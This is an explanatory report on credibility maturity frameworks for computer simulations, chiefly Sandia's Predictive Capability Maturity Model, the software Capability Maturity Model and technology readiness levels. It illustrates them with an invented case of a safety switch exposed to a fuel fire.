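# Maturity frameworks for scoring the credibility of simulations

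## What a credibility score is meant to tell a decision maker

A credibility maturity framework is a table of graded requirements for judging the evidence behind a simulation. A simulation, or computational model, is a computer program that predicts how a system behaves by solving or approximating a mathematical description of it. Each row covers one kind of evidence, such as tests of the code or comparisons with experiment, and an assessor judges how far that work has progressed. The best-known framework is the Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM). Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano proposed it in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (2007) at Sandia National Laboratories, an American laboratory that engineers nuclear weapons.

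Credibility scores are meant for decision makers such as an engineer who has to approve a safety switch that sits in insulating foam inside a steel housing. The switch fails above 150 °C, and she worries about a fuel fire around a housing already damaged in a crash. She can burn a few undamaged housings in a test pit, but she can't test every combination of wind and damage that might occur. For a fire around a damaged housing, she has only a simulation, which predicts that the switch will reach 138 °C.

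Before she signs, she also needs to know whether the program solves its equations correctly, how much of the 138 comes from approximations in the computation, whether the equations describe real foam and real fires, and how far the peak would move if the unknowns turned out badly. She needs these answers for her own question, because a simulation that works well for choosing between two foams may be useless for approving the switch. What engineers call the *intended use* (regulators also say "context of use") is the particular decision or question for which someone will use the results. The *quantity of interest* is the output on which that decision depends, here the peak temperature of the switch. According to a briefing from Sandia National Laboratories, how much evidence is enough depends on the question the decision maker will answer with the results and on the risk attached to a wrong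 decision.

Real cases of this kind are hard to discuss in public. Romero (2007) presented one from Sandia at a workshop on fire models, but had to leave out the device's geometry and thermal model because the information was sensitive. *Formulation of the thermal problem* (Dowding, Pilch and Hills, 2007) provides a simple substitute for others to try their methods on. It describes heat flowing in one direction through a solid slab, and includes a series of experimental data sets and a requirement on the probability that a surface temperature stays below a limit. The switch example, including its numbers, is an invented case of the same kind.

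### The evidence behind one temperature

*Code verification* means checking that the program correctly implements its algorithms and equations. It combines ordinary software discipline, such as version control and retesting after every change, with mathematical tests. In one such test, a tester makes up a temperature field, works out which heat source would produce it, feeds that source to the program and compares the output with the original field. The program divides the housing into a mesh of small cells, and the error should shrink with the cells at a rate that theory predicts. Halving the cell size should cut the error by a factor of 4 if the method is second order, and by 8 if it is third order. *Measuring and Communicating Progress in Predictive Capability* (Pilch, 2006) shows a test of this kind with a predicted order of 3.0. Two kinds of mesh gave measured orders of 2.93 and 2.89,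 and a third gave 2.18. A shortfall like the last need not be a programming mistake, but somebody has to explain it before anyone relies on that kind of mesh.

*Solution verification* concerns one particular run: it means estimating the numerical error in that run and checking for mistakes in its inputs and outputs. Suppose the engineer's analyst got 126 °C on a coarse mesh and 138 °C after halving the cells. The answer is still moving. A standard technique, Richardson extrapolation, estimates where it would settle:

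settled value ≈ fine result + (fine result − coarse result) / (2^p − 1)

where p is the order of the method. For a second-order method this gives 138 + 12/3 = 142 °C, so the mesh alone has used up a third of the 12-degree margin. The estimate leans on code verification, because it assumes that the program really achieves second order. If a bug had reduced it to first order, the same two runs would point to 138 + 12/1 = 150 °C, the temperature at which the switch fails.

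*Validation*, unlike either kind of verification, compares a model with experiment to measure how well it represents the real world for its intended use. The analyst simulates the test-pit burns and compares the predicted switch temperatures with the measured ones. Oberkampf and colleagues want the mismatch computed, with the uncertainty in both the predictions and the measurements included, because an experimenter never knows the heat of a fire or the reading of a sensor exactly. They also want verification done first, because otherwise the analyst cannot tell whether the model's physics or numerical error produced the agreement or disagreement.

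The accident is not one of the test burns, however, so the simulation has to extrapolate beyond them. *Uncertainty quantification* (UQ) means identifying what is uncertain in a simulation and computing how uncertain that makes its predictions. There are two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatory* uncertainty is natural variation, such as the differences in wind and fuel from one fire to the next, which further study cannot remove. *Epistemic* uncertainty is lack of knowledge. For example, the rate at which the foam conducts heat once it has charred may have a single definite value that nobody has measured. Doubt about whether the equations have the right form is also epistemic.

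The analyst should tell the engineer how often the switch overheats and how much that figure depends on the foam's uncertain conductivity. Suppose the analyst runs thousands of simulated fires with the lowest plausible conductivity, and the switch overheats in 1 fire out of 100. With the highest plausible value, it overheats in 9 out of 100. The analyst should then report "between 1 and 9 in 100, depending on the foam". Averaging the two into "5 in 100" would look like a frequency of accidents, though the number partly reflects ignorance about the foam. It would also hide that a laboratory measurement of charred foam could narrow the range considerably.

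Even careful analysts get different answers at this stage. Hills, Dowding and Swiler's *Thermal challenge problem* summarises how analysts approached the heated slab. They differed in how they described the material's properties and their uncertainty, how they measured agreement with experiment, and whether they used the experimental results to improve the model. All of them concluded that the slab would fail its requirement, but their estimated probabilities of failure varied by a factor of ten. A decision maker who saw only one of those probabilities would not have known that the others were so different.

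### Accuracy, credibility, maturity and adequacy

People who use maturity scores often confuse four terms. *Accuracy* is how close a simulation's predictions come to measurements. *Credibility* is how strongly the evidence justifies relying on the results for an intended use. *Maturity* is how complete and rigorous the work of building, testing and assessing the simulation has been. *Adequacy* is whether the results are good enough for the decision at hand.

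A simulation can make an accurate prediction even when nobody has reason to trust it. Suppose a colleague of the engineer builds a quick model over a weekend that predicts a peak of 143 °C, and a later burn reaches 144 °C. Nobody checked the mesh or the foam data. The mesh was so coarse that it lowered the predicted peak by 16 degrees, and a conductivity copied from the wrong line of a handbook raised it by 15, so the two errors nearly cancelled. Nobody had a reason to believe the prediction before the burn, and even afterwards there is little reason to believe the next one, since the errors might not cancel at all with thicker foam.

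In the opposite case, which is less familiar but probably more common in serious work, the prediction is reliable but too imprecise for the decision. Suppose the code passes its tests, the mesh error is small, and a long series of burns shows that predictions of this type can be wrong by up to 20 °C either way. The engineer can rely on the peak being between 118 and 158 °C, but she still can't tell whether it will exceed the switch's limit of 150 °C. If the switch could withstand 200 °C, the same simulation would be adequate.

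Validation can also be mature without the model being credible, because careful validation sometimes shows that a model is badly wrong. A high validation grade therefore reflects how thoroughly the analysts examined the model's errors, and the engineer still has to ask what they found. Pilch said the goal of an early version of the table was to measure the "maturity of evidence (not adequacy of results)".

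Oberkampf and colleagues expect accuracy generally to rise with the scores, but not in one-to-one correspondence. They had seen users take rising scores to mean improving predictions, and gave a counterexample. A team that has ignored uncertainty starts running its simulation many times and discovers that variation in the strength of some welded joints greatly affects the result. Its score for uncertainty quantification rises while the accuracy of its predictions stays the same, but the decision maker now has some idea of their spread.

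Oberkampf and colleagues deliberately left adequacy out of the PCMM. The US Department of Defense calls a model "validated" when its accuracy has been measured, its range of use is defined, and its accuracy meets the requirements for that use. Oberkampf and colleagues think that combining all three in one word causes misunderstandings between those who present results and those who act on them. They also argue that accuracy requirements belong to the project rather than the simulation, and tend to change with the decision maker's aversion to risk, the consequences of failure, design trade-offs elsewhere in the system, and the budget and schedule. If assessors graded the evidence against such a requirement, a change in budget could change the grade even if the evidence stayed the same. Because the PCMM leaves adequacy out, a completed table doesn't show whether the simulation is accurate enough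 for its intended use, which Oberkampf and colleagues acknowledge may be the most important question.

Whether the switch is any good is yet another matter. An accurate and thoroughly tested simulation may predict that it will fail.

### Two shortcuts that the PCMM's authors reject

Detailed physics is not enough to make a simulation credible, though judging simulations by their detail would take less work than all this checking. Oberkampf and colleagues "flatly reject" the claim, which they had heard from modellers, that higher-fidelity physics must bring higher predictive capability. They cite very large risk assessments for nuclear reactors and for the underground storage of nuclear waste. These stood up to hostile technical review only where the teams had also done formal work on software quality, numerical error, validation, uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis (finding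 out which inputs move the result most).

This could happen with the switch. An analyst who replaces a constant foam conductivity with a model of charring foam and escaping gas represents the physics more accurately. She may also add a dozen parameters that nobody has measured and make the program so slow that she can run it only on the coarse mesh. Still, the authors argue from experience and do not compare the track records of detailed and simple simulations. Their experience is of what reviewers demanded, which is not quite the same as what made predictions accurate. They also still value fidelity, which makes up two of the six rows in their table.

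The other shortcut is to trust the best analyst, and the main objection to it is scale. Oberkampf and colleagues acknowledge the "extraordinary value" of experienced people, but they describe analyses with tens of geometry files, perhaps hundreds of materials, thousands of fasteners or welds and tens of thousands of simulation runs. Even a very careful analyst will make mistakes with that much material, and some will go unnoticed without set procedures for checking the data. Oberkampf and colleagues add that software engineers learned from hard experience that large projects depend on planning and managing the whole process.

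Rider, Witkowski and Mousseau, in *UQ's Role in Modeling and Simulation Planning, Credibility and Assessment*, raise a second objection that also applies to small projects. Specialists tend to work on what they are good at, such as refining the mesh, improving the physics or analysing the results, and the weakest part of the work may be one that interests nobody. On this view, a framework is mainly useful for making people look at the parts they would have skipped. Reputation poses a further difficulty in the engineer's case, because an analyst who simulates accidents that nobody can stage has few chances to be proved right or wrong.

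### What a maturity table looks like

Each row of a maturity table is an *element*, a kind of evidence that assessors score separately. Each column is a *level*, or grade, and each cell holds a *descriptor*, the written requirement for that grade. Three rows from the draft that Pilch showed in 2006, slightly reworded, serve as an example. The draft's columns range from uses where a high risk of error is tolerable to uses where it is not. "Qualification" means the formal approval of a part for service.

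| Element | Scoping studies | Design support | Support for qualification | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code readiness | Judgment only | Software quality standards in use; regular tests cover much of what the application needs | Assessment against those standards; verification tests cover much of what the application needs | The verification tests also cover interactions between the code's features |
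| Solution verification | Judgment only | Analysts explore how results respond to mesh and algorithm settings | Analysts estimate the numerical errors | Analysts establish rigorous bounds on the numerical errors |
| Margins, uncertainties and sensitivities | Judgment only | Fixed-value estimates of margins; informal "what if" studies | Formal quantification, without a statement of confidence | Comprehensive quantification, with an explicit statement of confidence |

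The engineer's analyst, who ran two meshes and extrapolated, would probably get the third grade for solution verification. The weekend model would get the first grade in every row, despite its one-degree error.

Grades like these form an *ordinal scale*, meaning they have an order but no defined distance between them. In the row for solution verification, moving from judgment to trying a few mesh settings may take an afternoon, while moving from estimated errors to rigorous bounds may take months of mathematics, and for some equations nobody may know how to do it. The PCMM numbers its four grades 0 to 3. A 2 stands for more than a 1 but not for twice as much, so averages of these scores are hard to interpret.

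This report covers the schemes roughly in the order they developed from one another. It starts with the maturity scale for software organisations and the readiness levels for technology, then turns to the PCMM, its later versions, and the disputes over combining its scores and over their link to accuracy. It then covers the schemes that regulators apply to simulations of automated vehicles and to AI models in drug submissions, followed by an extension of the PCMM to machine learning. The last scheme is the set of levels that the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal defines for world models, which are models of how an AI system's environment responds to its actions.

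## The software Capability Maturity Model and technology readiness levels

In the 1980s software was becoming a larger part of what the US Department of Defense bought, and the armed services needed a way to tell which contractors could write it competently. The buyer of a large software system often expects it to keep working through decades of changes, but has to choose a supplier before there is a finished program to test. The buyer therefore has to look at how the supplier works. El Emam and Goldenson (1999), in *An Empirical Review of Software Process Assessments*, describe this motive and add that the British defence ministry and large commercial buyers had similar problems. Watts Humphrey of the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that the department sponsors, proposed a five-stage scale that drew on earlier experience at IBM. Work on what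 became the Capability Maturity Model (CMM) began in 1987. The model rests on the assumption that a weak organisation will become excellent if it adopts the practices of excellent ones.

### Five levels for a software organisation

The CMM gives an organisation a single level according to the practices it has in place.

| Level | Name | What the organisation has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial | Nothing in particular; results depend on competent people and heroics |
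| 2 | Repeatable | Manage each project: control its requirements, plan it, track it, oversee subcontractors, assure quality and keep versions in order |
| 3 | Defined | Write down a standard process for the whole organisation, train people in it, coordinate the groups involved and hold peer reviews |
| 4 | Managed | Measure the process and the quality of the product, and use the measurements to control both |
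| 5 | Optimizing | Prevent defects by finding their causes, and plan changes to technology and process |

Suppose the firm that wrote the fire simulation in the switch example climbs this scale. At level 1, two gifted programmers keep the code working, and when one leaves, nobody is sure which version the customers have. At level 2, each project has a plan and a record of versions, but other projects may do things differently. At level 3, all projects follow one written process, and colleagues review each other's code. At level 4, the firm knows from its records that reviewers usually find about six defects in a thousand lines, so it looks again at a module where they found only one. At level 5, it notices that many defects come from mixed-up units and changes its programming rules to make that mistake difficult.

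An appraisal begins when the assessors and a sponsor agree which part of the organisation to examine and whom to interview. The assessors can rarely look at every project, so they pick a sample, read the documents and talk to the staff. Each area of practice, such as requirements management, has goals, and the assessors decide whether the organisation meets them. To reach a level, the organisation must meet the goals of that level and of every level below it. A firm with excellent defect statistics but no version control would therefore stay at level 1.

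Under ISO/IEC 15504, an international standard that was emerging in the same period, assessors instead grade each process separately from 0 to 5, so a firm can score 3 for design and 1 for testing. The PCMM, with its separate score for each row, is closer to this arrangement than to the CMM.

The CMM soon inspired many similar models, including ones for testing, maintenance, measurement and the management of people. Industry, government agencies and the institute then set out to combine several of them in a successor, Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI). Organisations can use CMMI with either a single overall level or a grade for each process. It is still in use. In 2016 ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, took over the body that runs CMMI, and in 2023 it released version 3.0.

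CMMI's engineering practices include "verification" and "validation", but Oberkampf and colleagues warn modellers not to confuse these with their own terms. In CMMI, verification means ensuring that a piece of work meets its specified requirements, and validation means showing that a product fulfils its intended use in its intended environment. Suppose the specification for the fire program requires it to accept meshes of ten million cells and write its results in a set format. The program could meet both requirements while solving the heat equation incorrectly. Oberkampf and colleagues report that these definitions proved "of little utility" for simulation, so the Department of Defense and several engineering societies wrote others.

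### Whether higher levels go with better software

Organisations adopted the CMM on a large scale before anyone had tested it properly. By 1999 they had probably carried out thousands of assessments and spent billions of dollars on improvements based on them. El Emam and Goldenson point to a precedent from 1973, when Nolan examined the computing budgets of three firms, saw that they rose along an S-shaped curve, and derived four stages through which a computing department grows. The stages appeared in textbooks, but other researchers who tested them could not confirm most of the hypotheses and found that the signs of maturity did not reliably rise together. A level on any scale of this type bundles several practices, so it loses its meaning if organisations acquire them in no particular order.

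The early evaluations of defence contractors drew criticism of another kind. Bollinger and McGowan (1991), in *A critical look at software capability evaluations*, examined how the institute's programme graded suppliers for the department. In a later update with the same title, Bollinger and McGowan (2009) recalled that evaluators derived the level from 85 yes/no questions, an "astonishingly sparse data set" for a label that could bar a firm from bidding on federal contracts. Humphrey and Curtis (1991), in *Comments on `a critical look´*, understood the criticism to be that the grading was unfair and its basis too narrow. They replied that the article had a serious flaw, and pointed to the limits that the institute's instructions placed on auditors in awarding contracts. Still, buyers probably used the level at times, since it is easier to compare across bidders than a long report on strengths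 and weaknesses. Suppliers could also prepare for an evaluation by coaching their staff or offering untypical projects as the sample. By 2009 Bollinger and McGowan had come to regard CMMI as the best current answer to what important software needs at a minimum, though they did not think it sufficient.

Later evidence on outcomes comes from *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000), a study of 30 software products from one large IT firm. Higher maturity was associated with higher quality but also, by itself, with more development effort. Higher quality was associated with less effort and shorter schedules, presumably because there was less to redo, and these savings outweighed the extra work.

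An earlier conference paper, *The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement* (Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan, 1998), describes the design. The products came from a division that wrote 3.5 million lines of code between 1984 and 1996 for a system that planned material resources, and that was working hard on its processes throughout. The comparison is therefore between products that one division made at different times. The researchers fitted equations of this form:

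ln(quality) = a + b × ln(maturity) + terms for the product's size and complexity

ln(effort) = c + d × ln(quality) + e × ln(maturity) + terms for size and for the ambiguity of the requirements

The equation for cycle time, the time from start to finish, was like the one for effort. Because both sides are logarithms, each coefficient gives the percentage change in the outcome associated with a 1% change in the input. A 1% increase in quality was associated with 0.45% less cycle time and 0.61% less effort. Agrawal and Chari (2007), in *Software Effort, Quality, and Cycle Time*, cite a finding from the same group that a 1% increase in maturity was associated with a 1.589% increase in quality.

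A 1% increase in maturity has no obvious meaning on a scale with five grades. If the researchers entered the level number itself, moving from level 1 to level 2 doubles maturity and multiplies the predicted quality by 2^1.589, or about 3. Moving from level 4 to level 5 raises the number by a quarter and multiplies quality by about 1.4. An equation of this form gives each step a smaller proportional effect than the one before, whatever the data. It also assumes that level 4 is twice level 2, which an ordinal scale does not support. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than the exact value of the exponent.

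Clark (2000), in *Quantifying the effects of process improvement on effort*, used a larger sample of 161 projects and tried to separate maturity from other influences. He concluded that one additional level reduces development effort by 4% to 11%. If each level had the same effect, moving from level 1 to level 5 would reduce effort by 15% to 37%. The evidence on cost is mixed, however, and Agrawal and Chari also cite a study that found no significant relation between process improvement and development costs.

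Counting defects can mislead too, because a process may be better at removing the trivial ones. Hewlett-Packard set out to cut both its overall defect density and its serious defects by a factor of ten. After nine years it had cut the overall density by a factor of six, but serious defects by a factor of only 2.5. *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* (Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, 2011) reports this example and examines 7,545 defects from a single inventory system. One organisation wrote the system's 7.7 million lines over twenty years. In that time the organisation rose from level 1 to level 5, with a brief fall from 3 to 2 in the thirteenth year. The developer and the customer both checked the severity of each defect.

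About 60% of the defects were severe, meaning that they stopped the system or made an important function fail. A rise of one level went with a drop of roughly 3 percentage points in the chance that a defect found before delivery was severe. For defects that users found afterwards, the drop was about 14 points. The gains before delivery depended on the project:

| Kind of project | Severe share of defects at level 1 | Severe share at level 5 |
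|---|---|---|
| High complexity | 66% | 45% |
| Low complexity | 61% | 60% |
| Large | 69% | 44% |
| Clear requirements | 64% | 47% |

When requirements were highly ambiguous, the maturity level made little difference to the severity of defects found before delivery. A disciplined process is of limited help to programmers who do not know what the customer wants, and probably also to modelers when nobody has settled what the simulation is for.

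Harter and colleagues checked whether the teams' experience, turnover or size could explain the pattern, and none had a significant effect. The programming language also stayed the same. But over twenty years, anything else that steadily improved at the firm would look much like an effect of the CMM. Harter and colleagues acknowledge that results from one organisation may not hold elsewhere.

Agrawal and Chari collected data on 37 projects, most of them business applications, from four firms at level 5. Only the size of the software had a significant influence on effort, cycle time and defects, while factors such as the team's ability and schedule pressure did not. Their equations predicted effort and cycle time to within about 12% on average, but defects only to within about 49%. They conclude that high maturity removes much of the variation that other factors cause. This would benefit buyers,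 who often care more about a predictable delivery date than an early one. However, the sample contained no projects at lower levels for comparison, and with 37 projects a moderate effect can easily fail to reach significance.

All these studies have a selection problem. Firms mostly choose whether to be appraised, and those that pay for an appraisal may already be better managed or more concerned about quality than the rest. El Emam and Goldenson explain that the case studies are also biased because organisations that failed to improve seldom publish the fact, and organisations at low levels seldom keep the defect and effort records a study would need.

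Some organisations have reported large gains. Hughes Aircraft's software division spent about $45,000 on an assessment and $400,000 on a two-year programme, and estimated its savings at $2 million a year. A Motorola unit reported 890 defects per million lines of code (converted to a common measure) for its projects at level 2 and 126 at level 5. But the unit was running other quality programmes at the same time, and its level 3 projects were slower and less productive than its level 2 projects. Carnegie Mellon University (2004) gathered results from 23 organisations or cases that had used CMMI. Seven reported measured gains in quality, seven reported gains in schedule and six reported a return on their investment. These counts do not show how the rest fared on each measure.

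El Emam and Goldenson (Goldenson worked at the Software Engineering Institute) conclude that higher capability tends to go with better performance, and that independent teams agree reasonably well on most ratings. The later studies support the more modest claim that organisations at higher levels tend to produce fewer defects and probably need somewhat less effort. It remains unsettled how much of the difference the CMM itself causes. Still, the CMM has far more evidence behind it than most maturity models. *A measurement framework to assess software maturity models* (2025) cites a review of 409 articles from 1973 to 2017 that found validated models in only 12.

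### Nine levels for a technology

NASA developed technology readiness levels (TRLs) for a different type of purchase. A project that depends on a new battery or sensor may stall if the device doesn't work outside the laboratory, so the manager wants to know how far the technology has come before committing money. *Technology readiness levels* (Olechowski, Eppinger and colleagues, 2020) dates the scale to the 1970s, while Oberkampf and colleagues place NASA's pioneering work in the late 1980s. Experts regard TRLs as the most common systematic way to communicate a technology's readiness, according to *Appendix VIII*, a reference page from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending.

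The table summarizes the Department of Defense's version of the levels and shows how a hypothetical fire-resistant foam for the switch housing would progress through them.

| Level | Requirement | The foam |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers have observed and reported the basic principles | Chemists report that a certain polymer forms an insulating char when it burns |
| 2 | Somebody has formulated an application | An engineer proposes, on paper, to fill housings with a foam of this polymer |
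| 3 | Analysis and experiments support the critical function | A laboratory heats small samples and compares their conductivity with the predicted values |
| 4 | Basic components work together in a laboratory | Technicians fill a crude steel box with foam, put a dummy switch inside and heat it in an oven |
| 5 | Components work in a relevant environment, with realistic supporting parts | A realistic housing stands in front of lamps that reproduce the heat of a fuel fire |
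| 6 | A prototype works in a relevant environment | A prototype housing survives a burn in the test pit |
| 7 | A prototype works in an operational environment | Crews carry prototype housings on their vehicles during field exercises |
| 8 | The final system passes its tests | Housings from the production line pass formal qualification |
| 9 | The system has proved itself in real missions | The housings are in regular service and the last faults have gone |

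At level 9 the foam has travelled thousands of miles but may never have been near a fire. The engineer may be no closer than at level 6 to answering the question about a damaged housing in a burning pool of fuel. TRLs track a technology's progress towards ordinary use, but the conditions that matter most for safety equipment are usually abnormal.

A low readiness level may predict cost overruns and delays. In 1999 the GAO compared technologies in military and commercial products and concluded that programmes did better on cost and schedule when they started with mature technology. This is plausible, but the comparison does not show that immaturity alone caused the overruns. A programme that depends on something nobody has yet built is probably ambitious in other ways too, and might have run late even with ready-made parts.

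Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar (2015), in *Technology readiness levels at 40*, identified 15 difficulties that practitioners face when using the scale. For the 2020 paper, Olechowski and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven organisations about the scale, which supports decisions worth millions of dollars. Other critics had objected that the descriptions leave too much room for interpretation. One assessor may accept heat lamps as a "relevant environment" and place the foam at level 5, while another insists on flames and places it at level 4. Critics also complained that the scale is not connected to models of cost and risk, and gives no guidance on how likely a technology is to reach a higher level. A foam at level 5 may pass the pit test next month, or it may give off gas that bursts every housing, but its level today is the same in either case.

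Software fits the scale badly, since the descriptions assume hardware that somebody builds and carries into the field. Oberkampf and colleagues cite work by Smith, who studied ready-made and open-source software and concluded that TRLs would need significant changes before they could be useful for it. Clay and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they tried to adapt the levels to simulation software, and found that they could not leave out the kinds of evidence that the PCMM later graded. (Others have since written readiness levels for machine learning.)

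### The first scales for simulations

By the time Sandia published the PCMM, several groups had written scales for simulation itself. Harmon and Youngblood, whose work Oberkampf and colleagues summarise, started from the idea that validation produces only one thing, information about a model. Its quality depends on whether the information is correct, whether it is complete and how confident one can be that it is correct for the intended use. They looked at five inputs to validation: the conceptual model behind the simulation, the results of verification during development, the *referent* (whatever the assessor compares the simulation with), the criteria for acceptance and the simulation's results. Each of these gets one of six grades, which in abbreviated form are:

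1. Nobody has any idea of its maturity.
2. The developer asks for trust.
3. The simulation represents the right things.
4. Its representations are complete enough.
5. They are accurate enough.
6. The assessor is confident that the simulation is valid.

The colleague's weekend model would sit at the second grade. For more serious work, the word "enough" causes difficulty. Harmon and Youngblood, like the Department of Defense, counted adequacy as part of validation, so a simulation's grade could change depending on which switch was chosen. The department also accepts another computer program or an expert's opinion as the referent. Two simulations could therefore have the same grade even if one team had burned real housings and the other had asked a specialist what he expected.

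Logan and Nitta, who were concerned with certifying the reliability and safety of nuclear weapons, proposed two "meters", one for verification and one for validation. Each nominally has ten points, though Oberkampf and colleagues list eleven steps for one and twelve for the other. The verification meter starts humorously, with the code having a name and then a new name. Next come a user's manual, version control and the start of a basic set of tests. Higher up, developers have verified 90% of the code's elements, then 90% of its material models, models of contact between materials, and couplings between different kinds of physics. The top step is a fully verified code.

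These percentages are easier to check than "complete enough", but their meaning depends on the application. If the untested tenth of the material models includes charring foam, the code may reach a high step without any tests of the part that matters most to the engineer.

At the lowest level of the validation meter, a simulation simply runs. At the second, users trust it blindly, and at the third, someone has adjusted its parameters to match experiments. The next levels are, in order, solutions that no longer change with a finer mesh or shorter time steps, validated components, sensible responses to changes in the inputs, and validated models of the whole system. Near the top, the model predicts new experiments with little adjustment, and at the top, its uncertainty is negligible.

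A single ladder of this kind works only if everyone does the work in the same order. The analyst in the switch example compared simulations of the complete housing with test-pit burns, which is an upper step. But her prediction rose by 12 °C when she halved the mesh cell size, so she had not reached the much lower step that requires a mesh-resolved solution. One assessor might rate her by her best work and another by the first step she missed. Nolan's stages failed partly for this reason. Separate scores for the mesh and the experiments would avoid the problem.

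Two other schemes already had separate scores. Pilch and colleagues at Sandia drew up a table for simulations that support the nuclear stockpile, with nine rows and four degrees of formality, from research to the formal qualification of components. Several rows concerned managing a job, such as the request for service, the project plan and the archiving of documents, while others covered solution verification and uncertainty quantification. NASA released an interim standard for simulations that inform critical decisions, including those about Space Shuttle launches. It offered two scales, one with seven elements and one with fifteen. Both had four levels. The lower two concerned the basics of the model and the simulation process, and the upper two required evidence for the current application. The seven-element scale also graded technical review and the analysts' qualifications.

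### Why the PCMM's authors wanted another scale

Oberkampf and colleagues agreed with much of this earlier work. They wrote that grading a process helps managers find weak elements, decide where to spend money, follow progress over time and inform the decision maker. They also kept the graded scale that all the schemes shared. But when they tried to use the existing schemes, they found it unclear what the grades meant and what a decision maker should do with them.

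They describe this failing in terms taken from Wang and Strong, who had asked people who use and buy information what makes it good. Some answers concerned the information itself, such as its accuracy and objectivity, and others concerned its relevance, accessibility or presentation. Oberkampf and colleagues think the maturity schemes fall short mainly in presentation, and above all in how easily people can interpret them. A decision maker who does not understand a grade may make little use of it, ignore it or misuse it, and they warn that misuse could be disastrous.

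They traced the confusion to earlier schemes, which had not distinguished between grading the quality of the modelling work and grading the quality of its results. CMMI applies to an organisation's process and TRLs to a technological product, so neither assesses the evidence for a particular prediction. The engineer might learn that a level 5 firm wrote her fire program and that the foam in the housing is at TRL 9. Both facts are reassuring, but neither would help her judge how far the mesh had distorted the predicted 138 °C, or whether anyone had compared the program's predictions with a fire around a damaged housing.

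## Sandia's Predictive Capability Maturity Model of 2007

Sandia's engineers have to show that a nuclear weapon will not go off by accident, even in a fire or a crash. Giunta (2010), in *Overview of Verification, Validation, Uncertainty Quantification, and QMU*, describes this requirement as a limit on the probability of accidental detonation, with separate limits for normal and abnormal conditions, but his slides don't give the figures. If the limit for fires were one in a million, engineers relying on tests alone would have to burn about three million weapons without a detonation to be 95% confident of meeting it.

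In practice they can run few or no tests of a complete weapon. According to Giunta, who managed validation work at Sandia, some tests of radiation effects are off limits, crash tests cost too much, fuel fires harm the environment, and there are too few weapons to spare. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, but that explains only part of the shortage, because a test ban would restrict only the nuclear subsystem. A typical modern weapon has about 6,000 components, according to the National Academies. In October 2025 President Trump ordered new nuclear tests. By the following March officials had not decided what form they would take, according to The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*.

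*Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Pilch, Trucano and Helton, 2006) describes how Sandia used to compensate for gaps in its test data with conservative requirements, accident scenarios and assessments. Engineers asserted that the safety margin was large enough, and peer reviewers challenged the assertion, but nobody quantified the margin precisely. Pilch and his co-authors wanted a best estimate with a stated uncertainty instead, which relies much more on simulation.

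Giunta reports that almost every major verification and validation study at Sandia had found at least one serious error in the numerical methods or the physics. The mildest errors only made the code reach the right answer more slowly than it should, while the worst led to a wrong answer or no answer at all.

The PCMM, designed by Oberkampf and colleagues, applies to large programs that solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as temperature vary in space and time. It is meant to assess how mature the key elements of a modelling effort are, at a given moment, for a particular application. Sandia still used it mainly for nuclear weapons work when Hills, Witkowski and colleagues (2013) revised it in *Development of a Fourth Generation Predictive Capability Maturity Model*.

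### Four levels, tied to consequence and reliance

The PCMM has six elements and four levels, so its table has 24 cells. The levels have a general meaning that holds for every element:

| Level | State of the evidence | Uses that it commonly suits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Individual judgment and experience; convenience comes first | Low-consequence systems, little reliance on simulation, scoping studies |
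| 1 | Some informal assessment | Moderate-consequence systems, some reliance on simulation, preliminary design |
| 2 | Some formal assessment, with detailed evidence | High-consequence systems, high reliance on simulation, final design or support for qualification |
| 3 | Formal assessment, with precise and complete evidence | High-consequence systems where the decision rests mainly on simulation |

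Levels 2 and 3 both suit high-consequence systems but differ in how far the decision depends on the simulation. If the engineer in the switch example had burned several damaged housings in tests and used the simulation to estimate the cases between them, level 2 might be enough. She hasn't run those tests and would be approving the switch because of a computed temperature, so her case belongs at level 3.

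Although the levels carry these labels, an assessor is supposed to look only at the evidence. In Pilch's 2006 draft, the columns stood for the decision maker's risk tolerance. Oberkampf and colleagues dropped that idea because the likelihood and cost of failures are expensive to estimate for a complex system, and risk tolerance varies between people and is hard to quantify. Using risk tolerance also puts a requirement into the grade, since a tolerable risk is one that meets somebody's standard. The labels therefore matter later, when a project decides which level to require.

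The numbering of the grades is a convention. Seven months before the report came out, Pilch (2007) presented a version in *Verification & Validation* that had the same six elements but scored its four grades 0, 2, 4 and 6.

Oberkampf and colleagues are inconsistent about who has to review the work. At level 2, their executive summary calls for an external peer review group to make some of the assessments, while section 3.5 calls for an internal one. The detailed descriptions of the elements match section 3.5 and allow even an informal review. This inconsistency affects grades for high-consequence systems, which level 2 covers, because one assessor may accept a review by the analyst's colleagues and another may refuse it. At level 1, both general descriptions mention internal review, but the requirements for the individual elements do not. Only level 3 is clear that the reviewers must be independent,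 for example the customer or people from outside the organisation.

The maturity levels do not take documentation into account. Regulators require it for nuclear reactors and waste stores, and Oberkampf and colleagues also consider it important, but argue that records prove that evidence exists and do not improve it. Without records, an assessor may have trouble telling whether evidence is missing or just undocumented. By 2010, Giunta's version of the table had a seventh row for documentation.

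The next table abbreviates the descriptors. Every cell also requires some peer review at level 2 and independent peer review at level 3. An element reaches a level only if it meets the descriptors of that level and all lower levels.

| Element | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | Judgment only; little or no geometric detail | Defined geometry for major components; much simplification | Good detail for major components and some minor ones; limited simplification | All components as built, including gaps, material interfaces and fasteners |
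| Physics and material model fidelity | Judgment only; unknown model forms or pure fits to data; no coupling | Some physics-based models, adjusted to data from related systems; minimal coupling | Physics-based models of all important processes; significant adjustment to data; one-way coupling | Physics-based models throughout; minimal adjustment; two-way coupling; sound basis for extrapolation |
| Code verification | Judgment only; minimal testing | Software quality procedures; regular tests; some comparisons with benchmarks | Observed order of convergence for some algorithms; benchmark tests of some features | Observed order for all important algorithms; rigorous benchmark tests of all important features |
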